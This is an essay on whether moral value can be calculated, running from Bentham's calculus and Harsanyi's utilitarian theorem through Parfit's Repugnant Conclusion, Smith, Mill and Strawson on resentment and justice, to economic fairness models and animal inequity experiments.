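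Hutcheson dropped the symbols in 1738. In the preface to his fourth edition, he explained that some mathematical expressions had on second thoughts "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". One version of that edition still has the formulas because the printer went ahead before receiving his corrections. Hutcheson kept the axioms in words and still held that the good a person does is in "compound Proportion" to benevolence and abilities.

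Ten years later Thomas Reid, who had been reading Hutcheson, offered a more serious reason for giving it up. His *An Essay on Quantity* (1748) is about which subjects admit of mathematical proof. Pleasure and pain have degrees, he argued, but to treat them as quantities we would also need a standard unit and a way to tell whether one pain exceeds another by a half or by a tenth. Some things with no unit of their own can be measured through other things, as we measure speed by the distance a body covers in a given time. Until someone does the same for our affections, Reid thought, anyone calculating virtue can only "ring Changes upon Words". Hospitals now ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, but this doesn't really answer him, since we don't assume that a patient who reports an 8 is in twice as much pain as one who reports a 4.

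### Bentham's seven dimensions

Jeremy Bentham went ahead without a unit. In Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven things:

- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty
- its propinquity, or how soon it will come
- its fecundity, or the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- its purity, or the chance that the opposite kind won't follow
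- its extent, or how many people it affects

To assess an act, one assigns a value to each pleasure and pain it causes a person, both at first and later, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. One then does the same for everyone else the act affects and adds up the results.

Reid accepted that we can measure time, number and the odds in a game of chance. That covers duration, propinquity and extent on Bentham's list, as well as certainty, fecundity and purity where we know the odds. It leaves out intensity, which can decide the result. Suppose a treatment involves four hours of discomfort at intensity 1, for a total of 4, and offers an even chance of two hours of pleasure. If the pleasure has intensity 3, its expected value is 3 × 2 × ½ = 3, so the treatment isn't worth it. If the intensity is 5, the expected value is 5, so the treatment is worth it. Bentham gave no way to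 tell which intensity is right. He claimed that people already calculate like this when they value an estate by how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. But he admitted that they never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner will do with the land.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, found a measure of roughly the kind Reid wanted, based on people's preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain the method. Suppose Ann likes bananas most, then strawberries, then coconuts, and that bananas have utility 1 for her and coconuts 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a banana and a 30 per cent chance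 of a coconut, then a strawberry has utility 0.7 for her.

This works if her preferences among prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) satisfy four axioms. First, she can compare any two prospects. Second, her preferences are transitive. Third, if she prefers one prospect to a second and the second to a third, she prefers some mixture of the first and third to the second, and prefers the second to some other mixture of them. Fourth, under the axiom of independence, adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others never changes which of the two she prefers. She then ranks prospects by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

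The economist John Harsanyi applied this to ethics in 1955. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, his theorem has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person satisfies the axioms.
2. The moral ranking, of prospects as better or worse overall, satisfies them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

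It follows that the moral ranking goes by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u*₁ is the first person's utility, *w*₁ is a positive weight, and so on. (Harsanyi's original paper used a weaker version of the third premise, which allowed weights that weren't positive.)

The premises imply a sum even though they don't mention addition, and the main step can be shown with an example. Suppose Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and set the moral value of giving both coconuts at zero. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50 per cent chance of an apple in either lottery, and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of a strawberry, so the lotteries are equally good by the Pareto principle.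 Half the value of pleasing both therefore equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both equals the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

This step involves a moral assumption. Ann and Bob always fare equally well in one lottery, while one of them always does worse in the other, so someone who minds inequality can reasonably deny that the two lotteries are equally good. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe Harsanyi's postulates, including the Pareto principle, as "ethically loaded", which seems right. The theorem shows what follows from a set of moral views, so we can't use it to derive morality from mathematics alone.

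The Pareto principle also causes problems when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose two men are considering a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each of them, losing is worth −5, and walking away is worth 0. If each is 90 per cent sure that he will win, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their payoffs will add up to −4. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that when everyone faces known risks, we can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty is resolved, but that we can't do both under uncertainty more generally. They say this is essentially why Harsanyi's theorems don't extend to those more general cases.

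### What fixes the scale

Even if the premises are true, we can't compare two policies until we know the weights. Suppose policy X would give Ann a utility of 6 and Bob 2, while policy Y would give Ann 3 and Bob 4.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Total | Total with Bob's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

X wins by 8 to 7, but if we double Bob's numbers, Y wins by 11 to 10. Bob still prefers the same things and would accept the same gambles, just as a room gets no warmer when we switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If we multiply Bob's utilities by *w*, X wins when 6 + 2*w* > 3 + 4*w*, or when *w* is less than 1.5. We can learn from the gambles Bob would accept how much more he wants one thing than another, but not how strong his wants are compared with Ann's. This is why Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*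 (1991), calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian".

A simple solution is to score each person's outcomes on the same range, with 0 for their worst and 1 for their best. But if Ann's outcomes are torture and safety, and Bob's are plain and salted crisps, then giving Bob the crisps he prefers counts as much as saving Ann from torture.

The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring pleasure by counting the smallest increases a person can notice, and Ng uses this idea in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparisons between people. The method provides a unit, at least if pleasure is what matters, but it requires one noticeable step to be worth the same in everyone. A person who makes finer distinctions would then gain more from the same rise in income. Experiments on what people notice could not establish this equality. Measuring hormones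 or the firing of neurons has a similar problem, because the same physical change might do more for one person than for another. Health economists sometimes ask how many people with a small benefit would balance one person with a large one, but as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this method assumes that benefits add up across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove.

It helps more to assume impartiality, meaning that it makes no moral difference who is at which level of well-being. Ann at a high level and Bob at a low one is then exactly as good as the reverse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given this assumption and Harsanyi's premises, everyone's utility must be the same function of well-being, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. But we can apply this result only if we can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

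Harsanyi suggested imagining that one has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, with their tastes as well as their circumstances, and asking which policy one would prefer. He later called this mental operation "imaginative empathy". It requires knowing what another person's situation is like, which is different from caring about it, since a skilled torturer is good at knowing what his victim feels. The scale requires accuracy about other minds, and whether someone could have that accuracy without ever having felt anything similar is a question more about knowledge than about morality.

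Some economists have concluded that comparisons between people are meaningless. Harsanyi had a good reply, which is that anyone who ranks X and Y in line with his premises acts *as if* Bob's weight were above or below 1.5, even if they refuse to state a weight or deny that people can be compared. But this doesn't show that any particular weight is correct.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

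Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's numbers, which come from people's preferences between gambles, needn't be proportional to how well those people's lives go. This objection would remain even if we could compare people's well-being perfectly.

Suppose that utility is the square root of welfare, and compare giving Ann and Bob 5 units of welfare each with giving one of them 10 and the other nothing. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the utilities add up to √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 in the equal case and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 in the unequal one. The theorem allows this, and the resulting view is not utilitarianism. It is prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. (Economists have also devised formulas that penalise inequality directly.)

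Utility would have this shape if it were reasonable for people to be cautious with their own welfare and prefer 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs a further premise, that how good a gamble is for someone depends only on their expected welfare. An even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing it all would then be as good as keeping it. The philosopher John Broome, who has done much to develop Harsanyi's argument, found this implausible at first sight.

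In 1976 Sen made the point with an imaginary conversation, in which one character asks what the welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles, and the other answers that "these numbers reflect my introspection on the subject as do yours". Harsanyi never quite accepted that there was a problem. In 1977 he accused Sen of a "camouflage operation" for being willing to add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities while refusing to call them welfare.

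In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Greaves takes Harsanyi's side and argues that the dispute is about words. She suggests that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but "twice as good" had no settled meaning because it could refer to any of several measures, much as "twice the size" can mean twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to pick a measure and ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. Reid had made a similar point about the physicists of his day, who disagreed over whether the force of a moving body is proportional to its velocity or to the square of its velocity. He thought they would argue for ever, because they disagreed about a definition.

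Greaves is tentative about the history of the word, but her account explains why neither man could persuade the other. It also makes the victory less impressive, since "maximise total welfare" is much less informative if we define welfare partly by which gambles are worth taking. The more important result doesn't depend on the word. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, someone who thinks people should be cautious in gambling with their own lives has to prefer equality between people to the same degree. Few people would have guessed that these attitudes had to match, and calculation made it possible to discover this.

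### The coin and the unfairness

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single dose of medicine that can't be divided. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. If the doctor gives it to Ann, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. If the doctor tosses a coin, the expected sum is ½(1 + 0) + ½(0 + 1) = 1. On Harsanyi's view, the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

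The conflict is with independence. Giving Ann the dose and giving it to Bob are equally good, so independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving it to Ann outright. That seems right when one person is choosing between two equally good puddings, but with two people, the toss gives Bob a chance of getting the dose that he wouldn't otherwise have.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome replies that we left something out when we described the outcomes. If Bob loses the toss, he goes without the medicine. If the doctor just gives it to Ann, Bob goes without it and is also treated unfairly, which Broome counts as a harm to him. If the size of this harm is *f*, giving the dose to Ann now scores 1 − *f* and the toss still scores 1, so the toss is better and independence still holds.

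The harm can't only be Bob's annoyance, because the doctor would have treated him just as unfairly if Bob had never found out that there was a dose. Bentham's list doesn't include harms that nobody feels, so only someone with a broader idea of what is good or bad for people can use Broome's reply.

It is also hard to see where *f* comes from. Suppose the toss causes a delay that reduces the benefit of the medicine to 0.9. The coin is then better only if *f* is greater than 0.1. We can't learn whether it is by examining Bob. We have to decide how much unfairness matters compared with a slightly less effective dose, which is the moral question we began with. So in this case we do have to make the moral judgement before we can set the number that was meant to produce it.

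The number is still useful because calculation can extend a judgement from one case to others, even if it can't supply the judgement. If a hospital accepts a loss of 0.1 from a delay for the sake of fairness, it can't consistently refuse a loss of 0.05 in a case that is otherwise the same.

Broome's move risks making the axioms impossible to break, because we could redescribe the outcomes whenever someone's preferences seemed to break one. To avoid this, Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This restriction is sensible, but to apply it we need to know which differences are worth caring about, and we can't learn that from the axioms.

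Broome's reply also creates a technical problem for Harsanyi's proof, which assumes that we can freely combine one person's outcomes with another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this assumption harmless, because ethical theory can deal with situations that are merely logically possible. But if fairness is part of the outcomes, some of the combinations that the simple proof relies on are logically impossible. For example, Ann can't win a fair toss for the dose while Bob loses it without any toss. Other versions of the theorem don't need this assumption, but they don't fix a unique set of weights.

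### A proof that tells us only that something is wrong

Harsanyi's theorem ranks prospects for a fixed group of people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit considered choices that affect how many people will exist. His mere addition argument shows what a moral proof can and cannot do.

World A has 10 people, each at welfare level 10. A life below level zero isn't worth living. Adding 10 more people at level 4 gives the world Parfit called A+. The added people are glad to be alive, and the original 10 never learn that they exist. We can then compare A+ with world B, which also has 20 people, all at level 8.

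| World | People and levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | 10 at 10, 10 at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | 20 at 8 | 160 | 8 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, since it only adds people with worthwhile lives. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has higher total and average wellbeing. So B is better than A.

That may be acceptable, but we can repeat the argument starting from B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at a level of about 1.07, and after twenty there are more than ten million at about 0.12. If every step is an improvement, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it very hard to believe.

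The argument is valid, so we must either reject a premise or accept the conclusion, and philosophers have defended nearly every option. We could rank worlds by average welfare, which makes A+ worse than A. But adding people in torment at −9 would then improve a world where everyone is in torment at −10. We could count a life as an improvement only if it is above some higher level, such as 7. The scores are then 30 for A, 0 for A+ and 20 for B, which blocks the argument at the first step. But a life at level 5, which is well worth living, then counts as −2, and creating enough such lives is worse than creating one person who will be tortured. Larry Temkin has questioned whether "better than" is transitive. Others accept the Repugnant Conclusion and say we can't properly imagine such large numbers.

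The proof doesn't favour any of these responses, just as logic doesn't settle which belief about bullfighting to drop. But without the numbers, we would probably never have noticed that our convictions conflict. People decide which one to give up by asking which seems least certain after they have seen the conflict. Some utilitarians dismiss resistance to such conclusions as mere emotion, but that claim about where a conviction comes from needs evidence from outside the proof.

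### Feelings as data

A utilitarian can accept all of this and still deny that the calculation *rests* on feeling. Bentham's procedure uses facts about how much people suffer, but the person doing the sums needn't feel anything, just as an actuary can put a price on bereavement without grieving. A theory can therefore be about sentiments without being sentimentalist.

This defence is correct about the calculation. Someone could also hold that we know by reason alone that suffering is bad, perhaps as a self-evident axiom, so that no step of the argument appeals to the reasoner's feelings. Hutcheson would have disagreed, because he thought that a being with no moral sense could discover every truth about the effects of benevolence and malice without approving of either. The two views differ on why we accept the premises, but the arithmetic is the same on both.

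The defence is weaker when we have to decide which feelings to include in the calculation. Suppose Bob resents the doctor for passing him over without a toss, and a bigoted neighbour resents the doctor for treating Bob at all. If both feel equally bad, Bentham's calculation gives their feelings equal weight. Most people think the two cases differ in an important way, because Bob's resentment is fitting and the neighbour's isn't. We can't detect that difference from the intensity of the feelings, and we would have to judge who had been wronged before we could record it in the data.

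Harsanyi faced a version of this problem. In 1977 he proposed excluding antisocial preferences from the sum, and listed sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This excludes the neighbour's preference, but it also excludes Bob's unless we distinguish justified resentment from unjustified resentment. Harsanyi argued that our obligation to help other people get what they want comes from our goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. A Kantian could understand this goodwill as a commitment of the will, which requires no particular feeling. Hutcheson would have called it benevolence, and said that we approve of it because of our moral sense.

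## Sensed unfairness and the concept of injustice

Bob and the bigot may be equally angry with the doctor, but the doctor wronged only one of them. Adam Smith, who had studied under Hutcheson but saw no need for a special moral sense, thought feeling could explain this difference too. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he asked whose resentment a bystander can share.

Smith thought our sense that someone deserves punishment combines antipathy to the offender's motives with sympathy for the victim's resentment. We feel the antipathy when we imagine being in the offender's position and can't go along with what moved him. However great the harm, we can't sympathise with the victim's resentment unless we disapprove of those motives. We may pity a murderer on the scaffold, but if he rages at the judge we don't share his rage, because we approve of the judge's motives. Nor can we share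 the bigot's resentment, since we approve of the doctor's reason for treating Bob, but we can share Bob's resentment if the doctor passed him over out of favouritism.

The victim doesn't have to feel anything. Smith observed that we resent a murder on behalf of the dead man by imagining what he would feel if he could. We could do the same for Bob if he never learned about the dose.

Smith also separated resentment from hatred. If a man killed your brother and soon afterwards died of a fever, Smith thought, his death might soothe your hatred but wouldn't satisfy your resentment, because you want to make him suffer yourself, and for that particular act. This is why Smith connected desert with resentment rather than with dislike in general.

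Smith drew the boundaries of justice narrowly. In the race for wealth and honours, he wrote, a man may run as hard as he can, but if he jostles a rival or throws him down, the spectators turn against him for a "violation of fair play". Injustice does positive harm to particular people, and we may use force to prevent it. Someone who fails to return a benefactor's help is hateful, but he has only failed to do good, so he isn't a proper object of resentment and nobody may force him to return it. By this standard, the neighbour in the skylight story was ungrateful to J. but not unjust.

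John Stuart Mill also based his account of justice on resentment, in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), but his concept of justice was broader than Smith's. He observed that people commonly think a person deserves good from those to whom he has done good, and he listed gratitude among the acknowledged cases of justice. On Mill's account, J. could therefore have a claim against the neighbour. We can't tell from J.'s resentment whether Smith or Mill is right, because they disagree about whether resentment of that kind indicates injustice.

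### What makes resentment moral

For Mill, the feeling of justice is mainly a desire to punish someone who has harmed a definite person. It comes from sympathy and from the impulse to defend ourselves, which he thought all animals have. Human beings can sympathise with anyone, and are intelligent enough to see that a threat to their society is a threat to them. But the desire to punish "has nothing moral in it" until we subordinate it to the common good. A just person resents a harm to society even if it doesn't affect him, and resents a loss of his own, however painful, only if society has an interest in preventing losses of that kind. A shopkeeper who loses his customers to a better shop may be furious, but on Mill's view nobody has violated his rights, because society shouldn't protect him from fair competition.

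Both philosophers give reason a large role. Smith thought we form general rules of justice by induction, after noticing what pleases or displeases us in many cases. We then rely on these rules for most of our judgements, because feelings vary too much with health and mood. A judge can apply the rule against theft without feeling anything. But Smith found it absurd to suppose that reason gives us our first perceptions of right and wrong. He argued that reason can show that one thing leads to another, but can't make anything agreeable or disagreeable for its own sake.

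Mill gave reason a larger role, because he thought utility should determine the rules of justice. He pointed out that people's sense of justice supports conflicting rules. Some people think a more talented worker should earn more because he contributes more. Others think that anyone who does his best deserves equally well, and that the talented already have enough advantages. Mill thought that neither side could be refuted from its own point of view and that only social utility could decide between them. On his account, resentment explains why injustice feels so much more serious than inefficiency, but people could calculate which acts are unjust.

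This separation is sometimes hard to maintain. Suppose the authorities could prevent a deadly riot by hanging an innocent man. Mill can reply that everyone is safer under a rule that protects the innocent. But the man's complaint is surely about what they are doing to him, and he would have the same complaint if nobody else's safety were at stake. Mill anticipated part of this objection. He granted that people outraged by an injustice usually aren't thinking about society. But he said that a person whose resentment is really moral considers whether an act deserves blame before he allows himself to resent it, and feels that he is defending a rule that benefits others too.

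That answer is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the concept of injustice in terms of resentment. If we have to judge an act blameable before we resent it, we already have the moral judgement that resentment was supposed to explain. Smith's example of a race raises a similar question. The spectators can't go along with a runner who jostles his rival because the rival is to them "in every respect, as good as he". A rationalist will say that they condemn the runner because of this thought of equality, which is just Clarke's principle of equity. Smith could answer that they mind the jostling only because they imagine being the man on the ground. Without some concern of this kind, they might notice that the runner had treated an equal as an inferior, but they wouldn't care.

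### The demand for goodwill

P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is about whether we could still hold people responsible if prior causes determined everything they did. To answer this, Strawson looked at what holding someone responsible involves. He avoided the question of whether the judgement or the feeling comes first.

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much when he did it by accident while trying to help you as when he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Resentment is one of what Strawson called the reactive attitudes, which respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the corresponding attitude to our own conduct. In all of them we demand a reasonable degree of goodwill. Strawson wrote that "the making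 of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", so he didn't think we make the demand first and feel something only when people ignore it. A person can be prone to indignation without strongly feeling it, so his account allows for calm judgements.

Strawson supported this by looking at the pleas that reduce resentment. "He didn't see your hand" shows that the injury didn't express ill will, but we still demand goodwill from the man who caused it. "He's only a child" or "he is severely deluded" makes us suspend that demand, at least in part. We then take what Strawson called an objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. If our attitude is wholly objective, we can only pretend to quarrel with them.

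Strawson used this contrast against people who justify blame and punishment only by their good effects. They treat offenders like people from whom we no longer demand goodwill, so he thought they left out something vital in what we mean by desert, guilt and justice. Mill's account is partly open to this criticism. He included the desire to punish in the idea of justice, but the only reason he could give why society ought to protect a person's rights was general utility.

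Strawson gave reason a smaller role than Smith or Mill did. We can criticise a particular resentment, for instance by showing that the injury was an accident, and we can redirect or modify our attitudes. But he thought we could neither give nor need a justification for having reactive attitudes at all, and compared them to our habit of learning from experience, which people can refine but can't give up. He seems right that we can't give up these attitudes, but we may still be able to evaluate them as a whole, since someone might admit that we can't stop resenting people and still think it would be better if we could.

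The account also fits some kinds of unfairness better than others. Suppose a clerk's honest mistake leaves everyone born in March without a pension. Most people would call the result unfair before anyone had shown ill will or indifference. If officials then refuse to correct the mistake, people have someone to resent, but the arrangement was already unfair. A follower of Strawson could say that we call it unfair because we expect someone to put it right. But people also call it unfair that one child is born with a painful disease and another isn't, even when nobody can do anything about it.

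### Someone who never resents anything

Imagine a woman called Vera who has never felt resentment, indignation or guilt. She knows what people want and why they act, and she can tell when they are angry. If resentment is part of the concept of unfairness, she shouldn't be able to grasp that concept.

Vera could probably learn to use the word with help from Strawson's later work. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) recounts Strawson's 1995 reply to a critic, Rajendra Prasad, in which he listed conditions under which a person is responsible for an act: nothing overwhelming compelled him to do it, he had the means and opportunity to do otherwise, and, ideally, he knew what he was doing and chose it based on his beliefs and preferences. Vera could check all of these conditions, since none of them refers to resentment.

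De Mesel doesn't think Strawson had changed his mind. He distinguishes how the concept of responsibility operates, which the list answers, from why we have the concept. On his reading, we have it because we care whether people treat us with good or ill will, and we express that concern in reactive attitudes. Strawson had suggested in 1963 that nobody fully understands a concept without also knowing why we have it. Vera might then use "responsible" and "unfair" correctly and still be puzzled about why people have these words.

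The puzzle could affect how Vera handled new cases. According to De Mesel, compulsion belongs on the list because it bears on whether an act shows ill will. Someone who had only memorised the list wouldn't know whether to add hypnosis. But Vera can learn what the list is for, as a fact about other people, just as a colour-blind decorator can learn which paints his customers call red and what they like about them. When people who do feel resentment disagree, as they do about the talented worker, they and Vera will both be stuck.

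Suppose a woman never resents any slight, to herself or anyone else, but feels guilty as soon as she notices that she has taken more than her share. Strawson remarked that to imagine someone with one or two kinds of reactive attitude fully developed and no trace of the rest is to imagine "a moral idiot or a saint". This woman is a harder case for the view that understanding unfairness requires a tendency to resent it, because it would be very odd to say that she doesn't understand unfairness. She may understand it better than most people who resent things all the time.

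So the tendency to resent is probably not necessary. A sentimentalist can fall back on the view that to judge an act unfair is to judge that resentment of it would be fitting. The saint can make that judgement, and perhaps Vera can too. The rationalist will agree that Bob's resentment is fitting, but will add that it is fitting *because* the doctor ignored his claim to an equal chance. On that view, someone could understand the claim without thinking about resentment. The sentimentalist has to show that we can't explain such a claim without referring to what people may fittingly resent. Vera's competence with the word doesn't settle this, since she learned it from people who feel resentment.

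### A formula for unfair offers

Economists have tried to predict reactions to unfairness with formulas that Vera could use as well as anyone. They often test them with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in a 1982 experiment. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse the division, and if the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Proposers commonly offer 40 or 50 per cent, and responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

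In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this by supposing that people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, the formula is

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is the person's own payoff and *y* is the other player's. The second term is a penalty for having less than the other player, and the third is a penalty for having more. The weight *α* measures something like envy, and *β* something like guilt at being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *β* is no greater than *α*, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, and that *β* is less than 1.

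Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10 and the responder's envy weight is 1. If she accepts, she gets 2 and he gets 8, so her utility is 2 − 1 × (8 − 2) = −4. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses. With the same envy weight, accepting an offer of *s* below 5 gives her a utility of *s* − (10 − 2*s*) = 3*s* − 10, which is at least zero when *s* is at least 3.33. For any envy weight *α*, the lowest acceptable offer is 10*α*/(1 + 2*α*). This is zero for someone who feels no envy and approaches 5 as the envy weight grows, so under this formula no one refuses an equal split.

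The weight *β* mainly affects the proposer. If *β* is above ½, he prefers an equal split even when the responder would accept less, because each unit he gives up reduces the gap by two. If *β* is below ½, he makes the lowest offer he expects her to accept.

The formula gets a lot from two numbers, but it uses only the final payoffs. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) showed why payoffs alone aren't enough. In its experiment, proposers had to choose between an 8–2 split in their own favour and one other option, which the responders knew about.

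| Proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | about 44% |
| 2–8 | about 27% |
| None (he had to offer 8–2) | about 18% |
| 10–0 | about 9% |

The payoffs from accepting or refusing 8–2 are the same in every row. If a responder's envy weight is 1, accepting is always worth −4. Yet people refused the offer almost five times as often when the proposer had turned down an equal split as when his only alternative was to keep everything. Smith's account would lead us to expect this. An 8–2 offer shows selfishness in the first case but a little generosity in the second, and a bystander would find it hard to share a responder's resentment of a generous offer.

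Alan Sanfey and colleagues found something similar in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003). They scanned players' brains as the players considered offers to split ten dollars. Players refused offers of one or two dollars more often when they thought the offer came from a person rather than a computer. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, an area associated with disgust and other unpleasant states, and this activity was greater when players went on to refuse. Studies of patients with brain damage give more direct evidence on whether the emotion caused the refusals.

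The comparison with a computer changes two things, since a computer has no ill will towards the player and doesn't take home eight dollars. Sally Blount had separated these in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995). In some of her games a random device picked the split, but another person still received the rest of the money. Responders would accept considerably less from the device than from a player who stood to gain, even though the inequality was the same.

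Evidence also suggests that people refuse partly to communicate something. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser reported in 2005 that responders refused low offers less often if they could send the proposer a written message. Writing "you are greedy" doesn't reduce the gap in payoffs, so in Fehr and Schmidt's formula it shouldn't affect refusals. The finding makes much more sense if refusing is a way to express resentment, as Strawson's account would suggest.

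### Adding intention

In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004), Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger gave intentions a place in the calculation. In a simplified form, the responder's utility is

*U* = *x* + *Y* × *k*₁ × *k*₂

where *x* is her payoff, *k*₁ is her kindness to the proposer, *k*₂ is his kindness to her, and *Y* is how much she cares about returning like for like. We measure his kindness by comparing what he offers with the midpoint between the most and the least he could have offered. If he is unkind, *k*₂ is negative. Being unkind back makes *k*₁ negative as well, and the product of two negatives is positive, so retaliation raises her utility.

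When the proposer's alternative was 5–5, he could have offered the responder 5 or 2, with a midpoint of 3.5, so offering 2 has a kindness of −1.5. Accepting counts as neutral and refusing as −8, because it costs him 8. If *Y* is how much she cares about reciprocity, she gets 2 from accepting and *Y* × (−8) × (−1.5) = 12*Y* from refusing, so she refuses if *Y* is greater than 1/6. When his alternative was 10–0, the midpoint is 1 and his kindness is +1. Refusing would then be worth −8*Y*, so she accepts however much she cares about reciprocity.

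The formula matches the experiment so far, but it fails in the 2–8 case. The midpoint there is 5, so his kindness is −3 and she should refuse if *Y* is greater than only 1/12. The formula therefore predicts more refusals of the 8–2 offer than when he could have split the money equally, but there were fewer, about 27 per cent against 44. This is probably because people don't blame a proposer much for declining to keep only 2 and hand over 8. We could repair the formula by counting only alternatives that wouldn't leave the proposer with less than the responder. But to do that we have to decide how much sacrifice it is reasonable to expect from him, which is a large part of deciding whether he was unfair.

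The formula also makes a wrong prediction when the proposer had no choice. It sets his kindness at zero, which implies that the responder will always accept, but about 18 per cent refused. Those responders seem to have minded the inequality itself. Falk and colleagues concluded that their results fit models that combine intentions with preferences about how the money is distributed.

Such a model may predict refusals very well, but refusing an offer isn't the same as judging it unfair. A responder who needs two dollars for the bus can take them and still think the offer unfair. An envious responder might refuse four dollars while admitting the offer was fair. Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan found in 1996 that responders' anger explained their refusals better than perceived unfairness did. If the formula describes anything in the responder's mind, it may be anger more than the concept of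 unfairness.

Researchers could fit a formula to people's verdicts instead of their refusals. Suppose they did this in a society where everyone, including the lower caste, believed that lower-caste people should get a fifth of whatever there was to share. An accurate formula would classify an 8–2 split as fair. A reformer who called the split unfair wouldn't be mistaken about what people believed, so predicting their beliefs better wouldn't answer her. The economists' formulas still help us understand the concept of injustice, because they isolate what people respond to, such as the options an offender turned down. But to judge the caste system with a formula, we need to choose the reference point for a fair share, and we can't settle that choice with data about people's reactions.

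### Monkeys and children

If unfairness were mainly a matter of feeling, we might expect some animals to sense it. *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003), by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, reports an experiment in which brown capuchins handed a token to an experimenter in exchange for a slice of cucumber. The monkeys nearly always cooperated when a monkey beside them got cucumber too. They refused much more often when the other monkey got a grape, which capuchins prefer, and more often still when it got the grape without handing over a token.

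The psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out in 2004 that the monkeys had also refused cucumber when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage next door. This suggested that they were only reacting to the sight of better food. Brosnan and de Waal replied that refusals fell over time when the cage was empty but rose when another monkey was eating the grapes.

Many researchers then ran similar tests on other animals, with conflicting results. Oded Ritov and colleagues combined the data in *No Evidence for Inequity Aversion in Non-Human Animals* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments in which animals could accept or refuse a reward. Overall, seeing a partner receive something better did not make animals more likely to refuse. Other kinds of test might still reveal an aversion to inequality, but the capuchin experiment is no longer good evidence for one.

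Animals may still react to how someone treats them. *Social Disappointment Explains Chimpanzees' Behaviour in the Inequity Aversion Task* (Engelmann et al., 2017) reports an experiment that varied whether a person or a machine gave out the food, and whether a second chimpanzee was present. The chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when it came from a person, but a partner's presence made no difference. The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees were disappointed in a human who could have treated them better. This reaction looks a little like Strawson's resentment, though it involves no comparison of shares. It also fits Mill's view that animals have the raw impulse to retaliate but lack what turns that impulse into a sense of justice.

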